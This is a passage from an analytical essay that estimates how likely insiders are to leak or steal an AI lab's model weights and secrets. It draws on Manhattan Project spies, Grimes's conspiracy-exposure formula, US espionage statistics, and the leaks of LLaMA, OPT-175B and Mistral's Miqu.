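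One of them, Cairncross, gained access to atomic secrets. In 1940 he was private secretary to Lord Hankey, the minister whose committee supervised the British atomic programme, and he passed the committee's reports to the Soviets. Haynes calls him one of their biggest sources on the British work. A recruiter who found a student in 1934 thus helped the Soviets learn about a bomb project that began later.

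In a ring like this, the members' chances of becoming spies are correlated. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a ring of five forms among 1,000 promising graduates, and that otherwise none of them becomes a spy. The expected number of spies is 2.5. If the graduates' chances were independent, that would imply a 92% chance of at least one spy. The true chance is 50%, because if the first recruitment fails, the others don't happen.

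Discovering a member of a spy ring, unlike discovering an independent spy, is strong evidence that there are other spies, and it shows where to look for them. When Burgess and Maclean fled to the Soviet bloc in 1951, suspicion fell on their friend Philby. An AI lab that caught a spy would have good reason to investigate whoever had recommended the spy and anyone the spy had recommended, especially if the lab hires largely through its employees' friends.

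### Campaigns and persistence

A foreign agency's decision to target a company raises the risk for all its employees at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agency mounts a serious recruitment campaign against a company with 1,000 employees. If it does, each employee independently has a 1% chance of becoming a spy, and if it doesn't, nobody becomes one. The average chance per employee is 0.1%, which the formula for independent chances converts to a 63% chance of at least one spy.

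The correct probability that at least one employee is turned is 10%. A campaign almost always turns someone, since the chance that all 1,000 employees resist is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, but nine times out of ten there is no campaign. The limits from the arithmetic of dependence are 0.1% and 100% here, so knowing only the average rate tells us almost nothing about this probability. When a campaign does come, it turns ten people on average, which is worse than independence would suggest.

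Dependence works the other way if an agency keeps trying until it has one good source. If it approaches up to 45 employees one at a time, each has a 5% chance of agreeing, and it stops at its first success, it has a 90% chance of getting a source. Across 1,000 employees, that is an average chance of 0.09% that any one of them becomes a spy, and the independent formula would give only a 59% chance of at least one spy. The real chance is higher because the agency stops after recruiting one. The chance of at least one spy therefore equals the expected number of spies, 0.9, which is the upper limit.

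This example leaves out the risk that each further approach may reach someone who reports it, as Oppenheimer did. If each refusal carries a 10% chance that the employee reports the approach and the company shuts the campaign down, the agency's chance of success falls from 90% to 34%. Employees who report approaches therefore protect their colleagues as well as themselves. They provide less protection if the agency continues anyway, as the KGB did after Oppenheimer's report, trying to recruit him until 1945.

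Soviet intelligence did not stop at one source. Haynes explains that several sources let Moscow check whether a spy was exaggerating or feeding it false information, and that a senior physicist, a junior physicist and a machinist made an ideal combination. Moscow also tried to regain access after its sources left. By 1947 Hall, Greenglass and Seborer had all left Los Alamos, and according to Klehr and Haynes, Moscow asked its officers whether Seborer could go back. He applied for a civilian job there that May but withdrew the application a month later. A thief with stolen weights needs less corroboration, because running the model shows whether it works. An agency that wants only the weights is therefore more likely than the KGB was to settle for one well-placed source.

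### What carries over to an AI lab

The Soviet Union was an American ally for most of the period when these people spied. Fortune (2023) describes the excuse that they were "only" giving secrets to an allied government, which Oppenheimer rejected as treason. Haynes says that American counterintelligence ranked the Soviet Union fourth among its targets, after Germany, Japan and Italy. An employee who passed an American lab's weights to China today could not claim to be helping an ally, and the lab's security team would think of China first. Both differences suggest a lower rate of spying than in the 1940s.

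Ideology supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. No foreign government now attracts educated Americans as strongly as the Soviet Union did in the 1930s, and the most damaging sources at Los Alamos were believers who volunteered. An intelligence agency today would have to rely more on money, patriotism among its own citizens abroad and threats to relatives, so it would have to make more approaches that could go wrong. But Hall's case shows that a spy need not fit a recruiter's profile. In old age he said he had spied to preserve the balance of power. Wellerstein is wary of this later account and thinks youthful ego also played a part. AI labs employ many clever young people with strong views about who should control the technology, and one of them might reason as Hall did.

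The Manhattan Project vetted people extensively, but the results often made no difference. The big production sites turned away large numbers of applicants. Yet *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (Klehr and Haynes, 2023) describes how the project hired Hiskey after his former professors had told Army investigators that he was "an out-and-out Red". He was a brilliant chemist, and the project needed chemists. AI companies face the same temptation when researchers are scarce, and they lack the government's powers to investigate people. The Army could also remove Hiskey on suspicion alone, and it did so by calling him up as a reserve officer and posting him to a base in northern Canada. A company can dismiss an employee, but it can't choose where that person works next. In his last days before the posting, Hiskey introduced his Soviet contact to John Chapin, another chemist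 on the project.

The greatest difference is what the thief has to take. In August 1944 the head of the GRU sent the Soviet bomb programme 3,869 pages of material from Hiskey's contact, Arthur Adams, who had earlier delivered about 1,000 pages. At two kilobytes a page, the total is about 10 megabytes of plain text. Dean's frontier model of December 2026, at 8 terabytes, is some 800,000 times as large. Fuchs could remember much of what mattered, but nobody can memorise a model's weights. The rate of spies at Los Alamos is therefore better evidence about the theft of an AI lab's algorithmic secrets than about the theft of its weights.

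The atomic secrets and AI training tricks are alike in use as well as size. Haynes argues that the Soviets already knew the theory of the bomb and that espionage mainly taught them which engineering methods worked, so they could avoid approaches that had failed for the Americans. Training tricks would similarly save a rival AI lab time and computing power. Stolen weights, however, would give the thief a finished model, whereas the Soviets still had to produce their own plutonium and did not test their first bomb until August 1949, more than four years after Fuchs and Hall had begun reporting from Los Alamos.

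## Leak rates from known cases: Grimes's formula, cleared officials and AI engineers

The Los Alamos spy rate is based on a handful of people in one wartime project. Three newer sets of cases can also be used to estimate a yearly rate per person: scandals that insiders made public, Americans caught spying, and engineers accused of stealing from AI companies. The comparisons below apply each rate to an imaginary lab with 3,000 insiders, including employees and contractors but not cloud companies' staff.

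### Grimes's model of a shared secret

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes modelled how long large conspiracies could stay hidden. If NASA had faked the moon landings, for example, its peak workforce of 411,000 might all have had to keep quiet.

Let p be the chance that one person exposes the secret in a given year, and N the number of people who know it. The chance that somebody exposes it that year is

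φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Grimes treats φ as the expected number of exposures per year, so the chance of exposure within t years is

L(t) = 1 − exp(−φt).

This is the cumulative argument about theft, applied to exposure. It assumes that people act independently and that one leak is enough to cause exposure.

Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders had exposed. The first concerned PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. The third concerned misleading forensic evidence at the FBI.

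| Scandal | Who exposed it | People | Years | p, per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Edward Snowden, 2013 | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee | Peter Buxtun, 1972 | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| FBI forensics | Frederic Whitehurst, 1998 | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each secret came out. Setting L to 50% makes φt equal to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. For PRISM, φ is then 0.69 divided by six years, or 0.116 a year. Dividing that by 30,000 people gives about four exposures per million people per year. Grimes used this rate, the lowest from the known cases, to test the conspiracy theories. At that rate, a faked moon landing would have a 95% chance of being exposed within 3.7 years.

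At the same rate, a lab with 3,000 insiders has a 1.2% chance of an exposure in one year and a 6% chance over five.

Grimes calls his figures lower bounds, but a secret can, by bad luck, come out before the chance of exposure has reached 50%. PRISM was exposed after 180,000 person-years. On that evidence alone, the 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 0.14 to 20 per million.

### The error and the correction

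Grimes also considered groups that shrink as their members die, but he mistakenly inserted a φ that changed with the size of the group into the formula for L, which assumes that φ stays constant. A reader with the username nmrqip pointed out the mistake on the journal's website three days after the paper came out, in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016).

One of Grimes's examples starts with 5,000 people, halves the group every ten years and sets p at 5 per million. His curve for the chance of exposure rises to 12% after 14 years and then falls, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, explains that the formula treats the group as if it had always had its current size. After 50 years, when only 156 people remain, it gives a 4% chance of exposure instead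 of the correct figure of about 30%.

In March 2016 the journal published Grimes's *Correction*, which replaces φt with the integral of φ over time:

L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫φ dt).

In other words, one adds up the rates for all the years, as with a theft rate that changes from year to year. If the group stays the same size, the integral is φt, so the results for constant groups, on which Grimes based his conclusions, still hold.

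The error matters for AI labs because their staff numbers grow. If a lab grows steadily from 1,000 people to 5,000 over five years, the total is 15,000 person-years, the same as 3,000 people for five years. The correct chance of exposure at Grimes's rate is therefore again 6%. The faulty formula applies the final headcount of 5,000 to all five years and gives about 10%.

The corrected formula still has a smaller problem. It uses φ, the probability of at least one exposure in a year, as if it were the expected number of exposures. An expected number can exceed 1 but φ can't, so even with unlimited conspirators, the formula never gives more than a 63% chance of exposure in the first year.

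The result therefore depends on the unit of time. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, reused the same leak rate but counted time in weeks. He found that 2.1 million telecoms employees hiding a link between 5G and COVID-19 would have a 95% chance of exposure within 20 weeks. The same formula gives three years when time is counted in years. Replacing φ with Np, the expected number of exposures, gives about 18 weeks whether time is counted in weeks or years.

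At a leak rate of four per million, Grimes's formula and Np both give a lab of 3,000 people about a 1.2% chance of exposure in one year. At the FBI rate, the chance is 41% with Grimes's formula and 52% with Np. The choice of scandal therefore affects the result more than the choice of formula does.

### Public exposure and secret theft

In Grimes's model, a conspiracy fails when the public learns of it, so the 1.2% is not an estimate of the chance of theft. If an employee sells a lab's weights to a foreign agency and nobody finds out, the theft has succeeded, but it would not count as a failure in the model.

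The motives differ too. Buxtun and Whitehurst were trying to stop something they thought wrong, and few AI researchers would feel a duty to hand weights to a foreign state. But intelligence agencies recruit, pay and threaten people, and nobody was doing that to expose the Tuskegee study.

Exposure can also be harder than theft. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (*Episteme*, 2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen gives several examples of people who talked about a secret without managing to expose it. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, described the telephone company's cooperation with the NSA in 2006. The NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney also warned about the agency's surveillance. Little changed until Snowden provided documents. Buxtun also tried repeatedly before he succeeded.

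Grimes's rate therefore counts only the people who were believed and leaves out others who were willing to talk. A thief with a working copy of the weights doesn't need to be believed. If insiders were as willing to sell weights as to blow the whistle, and had the means, thefts would be more frequent than Grimes's figure suggests.

### Secrets that never came out

Hagen's main objection is that Grimes fitted his rate only to secrets that came out. Nobody knows how many similar secrets have stayed hidden, so the sample may be badly biased.

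The bias could be large. If ten surveillance programmes like PRISM each had 30,000 people keeping the secret for six years, and only one programme was exposed, the true rate would be one exposure in 1.8 million person-years, or about 0.6 per million. Someone who applied Grimes's method to the exposed programme alone would get 4.1 per million, about seven times the true rate.

Grimes conceded that using exposed cases might produce too high a rate, but answered that his other choices lowered it and that even small conspiracies such as Watergate had been exposed quickly. Watergate is another exposed case, so it does not answer the objection. His first point is stronger. For PRISM, he counted the NSA's entire staff, most of whom presumably knew nothing of the programme. If only 1,000 people knew, the rate is 123 per million, thirty times his figure. But there is no reason to expect this error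 to cancel out the error from omitting secrets that were never exposed.

His low rate also gives absurd results for small groups. A secret shared by 20 people would have an even chance of lasting about 8,500 years. The rate is valid, if at all, only as an average over large institutions where few people know the secret. A lab that gives 50 people access to its weights should not use it to put its five-year risk at 0.1%, because all 50 have something to leak.

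Hagen also objects to the length Grimes used for the Tuskegee study. Grimes counted from 1947, when penicillin had become an effective treatment and withholding it was plainly unethical. Hagen replies that the doctors had deceived their patients since 1932. Using 40 years instead of 25 lowers the Tuskegee rate from 4.2 to 2.6 per million, and the lab's five-year chance from 6% to about 4%.

At Grimes's own rate, a secret among 6,700 people has about a one in three chance of lasting 40 years. Hagen therefore overstates the case by treating one that lasted that long as a simple proof that Grimes's analysis is invalid. The example does count against Grimes's claim that conspiracies of a thousand or more people "quickly become untenable".

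Four months later, the same journal published Ross (2022), *Can You Keep a Secret?*, which sets out Grimes's derivation step by step and finds other limits. Ross notes that Grimes counts every employee of an organisation as a conspirator, and that the argument cannot rule out small conspiracies that don't need to recruit. Ross says only that the statistical argument can work against some new conspiracy theories if it is otherwise sound, which does not refute Hagen's point about hidden secrets.

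### Americans caught spying

Counts of convicted spies are a closer comparison for the theft of AI model weights. The US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, keeps a database of Americans involved in espionage. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017) analyses the 209 people in it, 67 of whom began spying after 1989.

Besides successful spies, the database includes people who tried and failed, people who defected or died before trial, and some who leaked to the press or broke export laws. Of the 67 recent offenders, 19 passed on nothing because the authorities intercepted them first. Snowden is in the database, so it overlaps with Grimes's data.

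Calculating a rate also requires the number of people who could have spied, but official totals of security clearances cover only recent years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* reported 4.9 million holders in October 2012 and noted that this was only the third government-wide count ever made. *Tackling the Security Clearance Backlog* (Aftergood, 2018) gives just over 4 million for 2016. By 2019 there were 4.2 million holders, but only 2.9 million had active access to secrets (ClearanceJobs, 2021).

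Suppose an average of 4 million people held clearances from 1990 to 2015. Over those 26 years, that makes 104 million person-years. Herbig found that 44% of the recent offenders had no current clearance, which leaves about 38 who did. That is 0.37 offenders per million cleared people per year, a tenth of Grimes's lowest figure. At this rate, the lab with 3,000 insiders has a 0.11% chance of a new spy in one year and a 0.55% chance over five.

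Dividing by the 2.9 million people with active access would raise the rate only to 0.5 per million. The more serious problem is that millions of clearance holders, like the Manhattan Project's construction workers, know nothing that a foreign agency would take risks to learn.

Clearance holders have also been through government vetting, and most AI staff have not. The Cato Institute (2021) used a wider scope and counted far more spies, identifying 1,485 people who spied on American soil between 1990 and 2019 for states or companies. That count includes foreigners and thieves of commercial secrets, so it can't meaningfully be divided by the number of clearance holders, but it does show how much espionage falls outside the cleared workforce.

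Of the 67 recent offenders in Herbig's data, 59% volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited 16, and friends or relatives recruited 11. If these proportions held for all spies, a recruitment campaign by one agency would explain only a minority of cases, and treating employees as independent would be a fair approximation. However, volunteers may be easier to catch, because their most common first step is to contact an embassy, and the FBI watches the embassies of likely buyers.

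Money was a motive for only 28% of the recent group, down from 45% of those who began in the 1980s. Divided loyalties were the next most common motive, at 22%, and high salaries at AI companies would do little about those.

### Thefts from AI companies

Two cases against AI engineers show what insiders are known to have taken, or stand accused of taking.

Linwei Ding was a software engineer at Google. According to his indictment, he began copying confidential material into the Notes application on his work laptop in May 2022, then converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Over about a year, he took more than 500 files, which described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training and running models. The trade secrets he was charged with stealing did not include model weights.

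Google did not detect these uploads at the time. In December 2023 it noticed another upload, which Ding explained as a record of his own work. Google then learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. It searched its logs and found the earlier uploads, more than a year and a half after the first one. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government, and seven counts of stealing trade secrets.

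In August 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI filed a civil lawsuit against Xuechen Li, an early engineer there who had accepted a job at its rival OpenAI. xAI alleged that Li had copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage a few days before he resigned. It said that it discovered the copying about two weeks later in a review of its security logs, and that Li admitted it in writing. In September a federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI, without deciding whether he was liable. xAI's allegations centred on confidential information about its technology rather than the theft of a complete set of weights.

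Turning two cases into a rate requires guessing how many people could have done the same. Suppose that an average of 10,000 people at the leading American AI companies had access to comparable secrets from 2022 to 2025. Two thefts in 40,000 person-years is 50 per million people per year. The lab with 3,000 insiders would then have a 14% chance of such a theft in one year and 53% over five. Even if the accusation against Li is true, he was not working for a foreign state. Counting only Ding halves the rate and lowers the chances to 7% and 31%.

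These figures are very uncertain. Even if 10,000 is right, two cases are compatible with any rate from 6 to 180 per million, which means a yearly chance between 2% and 42%. Both cases also involved secrets that fit on a laptop, so we can't use them to estimate how often someone could get several terabytes of weights past the company's controls.

### From the yearly rate to the share of staff

Dean assumes that 0.5% to 1% of privileged staff are compromised at a given moment. The rates from Herbig and the AI cases count people who turn each year. Multiplying Dean's share by five years would count the same spy five times.

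If the number of spies is roughly steady, the two are linked by a simple rule:

share compromised at one time ≈ share who turn each year × average years of service.

For example, if one employee in 10,000 becomes a spy each year and remains one for five years, about one employee in 2,000 is a spy at any time.

Of the 48 recent offenders in Herbig's figures who passed on information, 14 spied for less than a year, 22 for one to five years and 12 for longer. If these groups averaged six months, three years and ten years respectively, the overall average is roughly four years. John Walker, whose case led to the creation of PERSEREC, spied on the US Navy for 20 years.

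The true average is probably higher. Herbig calls it "heartening" that the share of offenders with long careers fell from 37% among those who began before 1980 to 18% among those who began after 1989. But someone who began spying in 2012 could not have had a five-year career by 2015, when the data end. Some of the recent group's longest-serving spies may also be missing from the count because they were still spying.

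If staff serve four years, Dean's 0.5% means that about 0.125% of them become spies each year, and 1% means 0.25%. In a lab with 3,000 insiders, that is roughly four to eight new spies a year. Herbig's yearly rate for clearance holders converts to 1.5 known spies per million at any moment. Dean's lower figure is 5,000 per million, more than 3,000 times as high.

Undetected spies affect both sides of the rule, because they are missing from the yearly count and they stay longer. Suppose a spy has a 5% yearly chance of being caught and a 10% yearly chance of stopping unnoticed. Security then catches one spy in three, and the average spy stays active for nearly seven years. A company that catches one spy a year would have three employees becoming spies each year and 20 spies on its staff. If its yearly chance of catching each spy were 50%, catching one a year would mean it had only two on its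 staff.

At a young company where most employees have worked for less than two years, the share who are spies will be lower than the rule predicts, because agencies have had less time to recruit them. This doesn't hold if an agency gets its existing spies hired there.

### The rates applied to one lab

The table puts each rate into the same formula, 1 − exp(−3,000rt), where r is the yearly rate per person and t the number of years. The Los Alamos rate is the four known spies divided by about 4,000 staff and by three years. Dean's row assumes four years of service. None of the rows gives the chance that someone steals the weights, because a spy still has to reach them and get them out.

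| Basis | Per million people per year | Chance in one year | Chance in five years | Likely error for a lab worried about spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbig: cleared Americans caught since 1990 | 0.37 | 0.11% | 0.55% | Too low: leaves out uncaught spies, and most clearance holders are poor targets |
| Grimes: PRISM | 4.1 | 1.2% | 6% | Unclear: misses secret thefts and counts staff who knew nothing, but uses only an exposed secret |
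| Two AI cases, assuming 10,000 people with access | 50 | 14% | 53% | Probably too low for stolen secrets: leaves out undetected thefts and quiet dismissals |
| Grimes: FBI forensics | 245 | 52% | 97% | Unclear, for the same reasons as PRISM |
| Los Alamos staff | 333 | 63% | 99% | Slightly too low: some Soviet sources may still be unknown |
| Dean: 0.5% to 1% compromised | 1,250 to 2,500 | 98% to 99.9% | over 99.99% | Unclear: an assumption, not a count |

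The undercount would remain even with better security. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), which discusses the evidence AI companies could give about their staff, warns that foreign agents are difficult to catch even with world-class personnel security. Herbig also expects that there are other spies nobody has discovered.

The undercount is smallest for Los Alamos because of the Soviet records and decoded cables. Even so, four of the seven known spies on the American bomb project were not publicly identified for half a century or more. If the same proportion of cleared Americans who spied are still unknown, Herbig's rate rises from 0.37 to about 0.85 per million, and the lab's yearly chance rises from 0.11% to only 0.26%.

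Undetected spies alone are therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. For the lab to have an even chance of a new spy each year, there would have to be more than 600 uncaught spies for every cleared American caught spying. Much of the gap must come from differences in who has something worth stealing. In the Manhattan Project, the rate among the best-informed thousand was up to 600 times the rate for the whole workforce. If spies were equally concentrated among the best-informed clearance holders, about 0.09% of that group would be known spies at any one time. For Dean's 0.5% to be right, there would then have to be nearly five uncaught spies for each one caught, which is high but not absurd.

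## Weights given to outside users: OPT-175B, LLaMA and Mistral's leaked model

Any estimate of how many employees become spies depends on a guess about how many were never caught. Leaks onto the public internet are easier to count, because anyone can see the file. Several AI developers have given complete weights to outside users on condition that they not share them, so we can compare the cumulative-probability argument with what happened. In this section, "holders" means these outside users, whether individual researchers or institutions, and excludes the developer's own employees and contractors.

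### How LLaMA leaked

On 24 February 2023, Meta (2023) announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Academics, industry research laboratories and people in government or civil society could apply for a copy, and Meta decided each application case by case. The licence allowed only non-commercial research. Successful applicants received a link to download the files.

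*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a paper from the same month, called this kind of arrangement unreliable as a technical safeguard. Researchers share things within their circles, and a developer can't fully monitor whether an approved user sends the weights to someone else. But the paper counted an application process as a barrier to sharing.

Meta's limits on who could access LLaMA lasted a week. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that on Friday 3 March someone posted a link to the models on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link was to a torrent, which lets people download a file from one another's computers, so Meta had no single server to shut down.

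The programmer Shawn Presser, writing as shawwn (2023), recalled that the torrent was going to take him more than 16 hours, so he looked through the parts that had already arrived. He found the download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had included it by accident. The link still worked, and Presser told everyone about it. Meta switched it off within two hours. About 90 minutes later he had put a full copy on a storage service that charges nothing for downloads, and he assumed that thousands of people got the models that way.

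Presser thought the leaker was an approved outsider, not a Meta employee, and that Meta could identify the person by matching the link against its records. Both inferences are reasonable, but the approved user may have forwarded the link to whoever posted it.

Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement printed in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, it said some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its release strategy. It also asked websites to remove copies. On 20 March, 17 days after the 4chan post, Meta (2023) demanded through an agent that the code-hosting site GitHub take down Presser's download script, and GitHub applied the demand to a network of 403 repositories. These requests could not remove the copies already on people's computers. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to everyone.

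In a June letter, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked how many people Meta had approved for access to LLaMA and what safeguards it had used to stop the models spreading (US Senate, 2023). Meta's announcement of Llama 2 mentions more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA (Meta, 2023). Meta may not have approved all of them, so the calculations below use a range of numbers.

### OPT-175B, shared on the same terms

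Ten months earlier, in May 2022, Meta had offered researchers OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3. The rules on who could apply had almost the same wording as those Meta later used for LLaMA, but no leak of OPT-175B is known.

By 26 July 2022, Meta had received more than 4,500 requests for OPT-175B and granted access to 668 "entities" in 49 countries, roughly 15% of those who asked (Meta, 2022). These included about 300 universities and 80 industrial laboratories. Staff screened each request by hand and gave priority to applicants who had publications, an institutional email address and a detailed research plan.

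On the forecasting site Metaculus, 57 people predicted whether a leak or hack would make OPT-175B's weights public before 2023. The question, Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), resolved No on 1 January 2023. A companion question, Metaculus' *Will Facebook decide to make the weights of the 175B parameter model* (2022), also resolved No, so Meta had not published the weights itself, which would have removed the reason to leak them.

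The forecasters put the chance of a leak at 1%. Spread over 668 independent holders, that is about 1 in 66,000 each, and at that rate even a thousand LLaMA holders would have had only a 1.5% chance of a leak. But the forecasters may have given the 1% figure when most of the period had already passed.

The question was also limited to public leaks, so the answer would not have changed if a holder had quietly given OPT-175B to a friend at another university or to an intelligence agency.

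### The leak chance per holder

One leak among N holders suggests that each holder had a 1/N chance of leaking the file, or 0.1% if LLaMA had 1,000 holders. The same calculation gives zero for OPT-175B, which had no leaks among 668 holders, but that record is compatible with any chance up to about 0.45% per holder. If the chance were higher, the probability that all 668 would keep the file private would be below 5%.

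The two results are consistent if each holder had a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, since OPT-175B would then have had a 49% chance of leaking and a 51% chance of not leaking. They conflict only when we account for time. LLaMA's holders kept the weights private for one week. At least 668 holders had OPT-175B from 26 July to the end of the year, nearly 23 weeks, for a total of about 15,200 holder-weeks without a public leak.

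The first column below is the assumed average number of LLaMA holders during that first week.

| LLaMA holders | Leak rate per holder per week | OPT-175B leaks expected at that rate | Chance of both outcomes at the best single rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 152 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 15 | 2% |
| 5,000 | 0.02% | 3 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.5 | 18% |

The last column uses the common weekly rate that makes the actual pair of outcomes, a LLaMA leak within a week and no OPT-175B leak, as likely as possible. With 1,000 LLaMA holders, that rate gives LLaMA a 6% chance of leaking in its first week and OPT-175B a 38% chance of not leaking at all, so the chance of both is about 2%.

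It is hard to believe that OPT-175B and LLaMA had the same leak rate per user unless Meta approved many thousands of LLaMA users within days. Meta had taken twelve weeks to approve 668 users for OPT-175B.

Even the LLaMA rate is a poor guide to other holders, for two reasons. First, nobody needs to leak a file that is already public, so after the first leak we can't learn how many other holders would have leaked it later. Second, a "holder" can be one person or a whole laboratory. If each of the 668 entities let five people copy OPT-175B, the upper limit on the leak rate falls from 0.45% per entity to 0.09% per person.

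### Why one leaked and the other didn't

Meta received about 13 times as many requests per day for LLaMA as for OPT-175B (over 100,000 in about five months, compared with 4,500 in under three). Some of the interest in LLaMA came from the leak itself, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in demand beforehand. But LLaMA also matched or beat much larger models in tests, including GPT-3. People who were curious about OPT also had a legal alternative, since Meta let anyone download the smaller versions, up to 66 billion parameters, while it restricted all four sizes of LLaMA.

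LLaMA was also far easier to run than OPT-175B. At two bytes per parameter, OPT-175B takes up about 350 gigabytes and the largest LLaMA about 130. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that Meta's code for OPT-175B needed 16 Nvidia V100 chips, and presented this as a low requirement. The largest LLaMA ran on a single A100, a newer Nvidia chip that Presser said cost about $2 an hour. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the 13-billion-parameter version ran on a MacBook. Few 4chan users could have run OPT-175B, so a leaker would have earned little gratitude there.

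Fear of being traced explains less. Applicants for both models had to identify themselves to Meta, and someone who leaves a personal download link in a public torrent probably hasn't thought much about getting caught. This fear may matter more when the developer warns people that it has marked their copies.

Demand and ease of use are common causes that affect every holder at once. Suppose half of all restricted models are highly sought after and each holder of such a model has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, while for the other half the chance is 0.001%. With 1,000 holders, a popular model has a 99% chance of leaking and an unpopular one a 1% chance, for an average of 50%. Putting the average chance per holder, 0.25%, into the formula for independent chances gives 92%, which is too high for most releases like OPT-175B and slightly too low for most releases like LLaMA.

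### Mistral's early customers

Mistral, a French AI company, gave a model to far fewer holders but still lost control of it. In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared on 4chan. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it, according to VentureBeat. The file was an old model that Mistral had retrained to start working with "a few selected customers"; Mensch did not say how many. The Decoder reports that the model was based on Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, so the customers could have had it for about six months at most.

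If "a few" means ten customers, one leak gives a rate of 10% per customer. But an employee of the customer leaked the file, so it makes more sense to count people. If 20 people at each customer could copy the file, the rate is 0.5% per person. Both rates are probably too high for customers in general, for the reason Hagen gave in criticising Grimes's leak rate. People know about Mistral's arrangement because it failed, and nobody has a list of the companies that gave a model to ten customers without a leak.

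Even so, the Mistral leak is evidence against judging the danger by the number of holders alone. It came from a handful of customers, while the 668 institutions with OPT-175B produced none. Miqu, the leaked model, was more capable than OPT-175B and easier to run. It matched or beat Mistral's best openly published model in most early tests, and someone had quantised the leaked copy, rounding its numbers to make the file smaller. The watermark in the copy didn't deter the leaker, who may not have known about it.

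### NovelAI and AlphaFold 3

NovelAI's image models leaked even though the company, which sells AI-generated stories and pictures, hadn't given them to outside users. The only account used here is an anonymous Japanese post by the Hugging Face user stopleakedmodel (2023), *2022年10月6日NovelAIのGitHubとセカンダリリポジトリ不正なアクセスで学習済みモデルが流出*, which dates the leak to 6 October 2022 and blames unauthorised access to NovelAI's GitHub account and secondary repositories. If that is right, an intruder took the weights, and an estimate of the chance that each outside holder leaks them doesn't apply to this case.

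Another image model, Stable Diffusion, had reportedly appeared on 4chan two months earlier, according to the AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn*. Its developer was about to publish the model, so the leak only made it available sooner.

AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, is closer to OPT-175B. Maginative's *Google DeepMind Makes AlphaFold 3 Open Source for Academia* explains that anyone can download the code, but only academic researchers can get the weights, and only on request. The request form, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, tells applicants that their copy of the weights will contain an identifier unique to their request and that Google may keep records of their downloads. Anyone who leaked their copy would therefore know that it might be traced to them. This is less of a deterrent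 inside a large institution, because the terms allow colleagues to share one copy, and the identifier would then show which request the copy came from but not who leaked it.

No leak of the AlphaFold 3 weights is widely known, about two years after Google DeepMind began giving them out, though there may have been an obscure leak or private sharing. If 1,000 institutions had held the weights for two years without a leak, the chance of a leak per institution would be below about 0.15% a year. The upper limit from OPT-175B is about 1% a year. But the real number of holders is unknown, and the identifiers may not be the reason no leak is known, because companies that can't get the original have legal substitutes. *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package* offers seven published models with the same architecture.

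| Weights | Outside holders | Time | Outcome | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 100 to 10,000 assumed | 7 days | Public leak | Willing sharer, probably |
| OPT-175B | 668 by July 2022 | 8 months, to January 2023 | No public leak | None |
| Mistral's Miqu | "A few" customers, number not given | At most about 6 months | Public leak | Willing sharer |
| NovelAI's image models | None known | Unclear | Public leak | Intruder, by an anonymous account |
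| AlphaFold 3 | Unknown | About 2 years | No widely known leak | None |

None of these leaks is known to have started with someone who had the file and left it unprotected. But that person might never learn that the file had been copied, and whoever copied it would have no reason to say where it came from.

### A company that gives nobody a copy

A few weeks after the LLaMA leak, the financial data company Bloomberg described its language model for finance in *BloombergGPT* (2023) but kept the weights private. The paper notes that even limiting access to selected researchers may not prevent a leak. Bloomberg had a further reason to worry, because people can extract pieces of the training data from a model's weights and Bloomberg's archive is a large part of its business.

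For a company like that, the LLaMA rate measures only how likely a person is to be willing to leak the weights. An approved LLaMA user already had the whole file on a private computer and only had to decide to share it. An employee also has to get past the access controls and move the file out unnoticed. If 300 employees can read the weights and 0.1% of them would leak if they could (the LLaMA figure for 1,000 holders), the chance of a leak is 26% with no further controls. Using the invented chances given earlier for getting past the controls and moving the file out, it falls to 7% under loose controls and 1.2% under tight ones.

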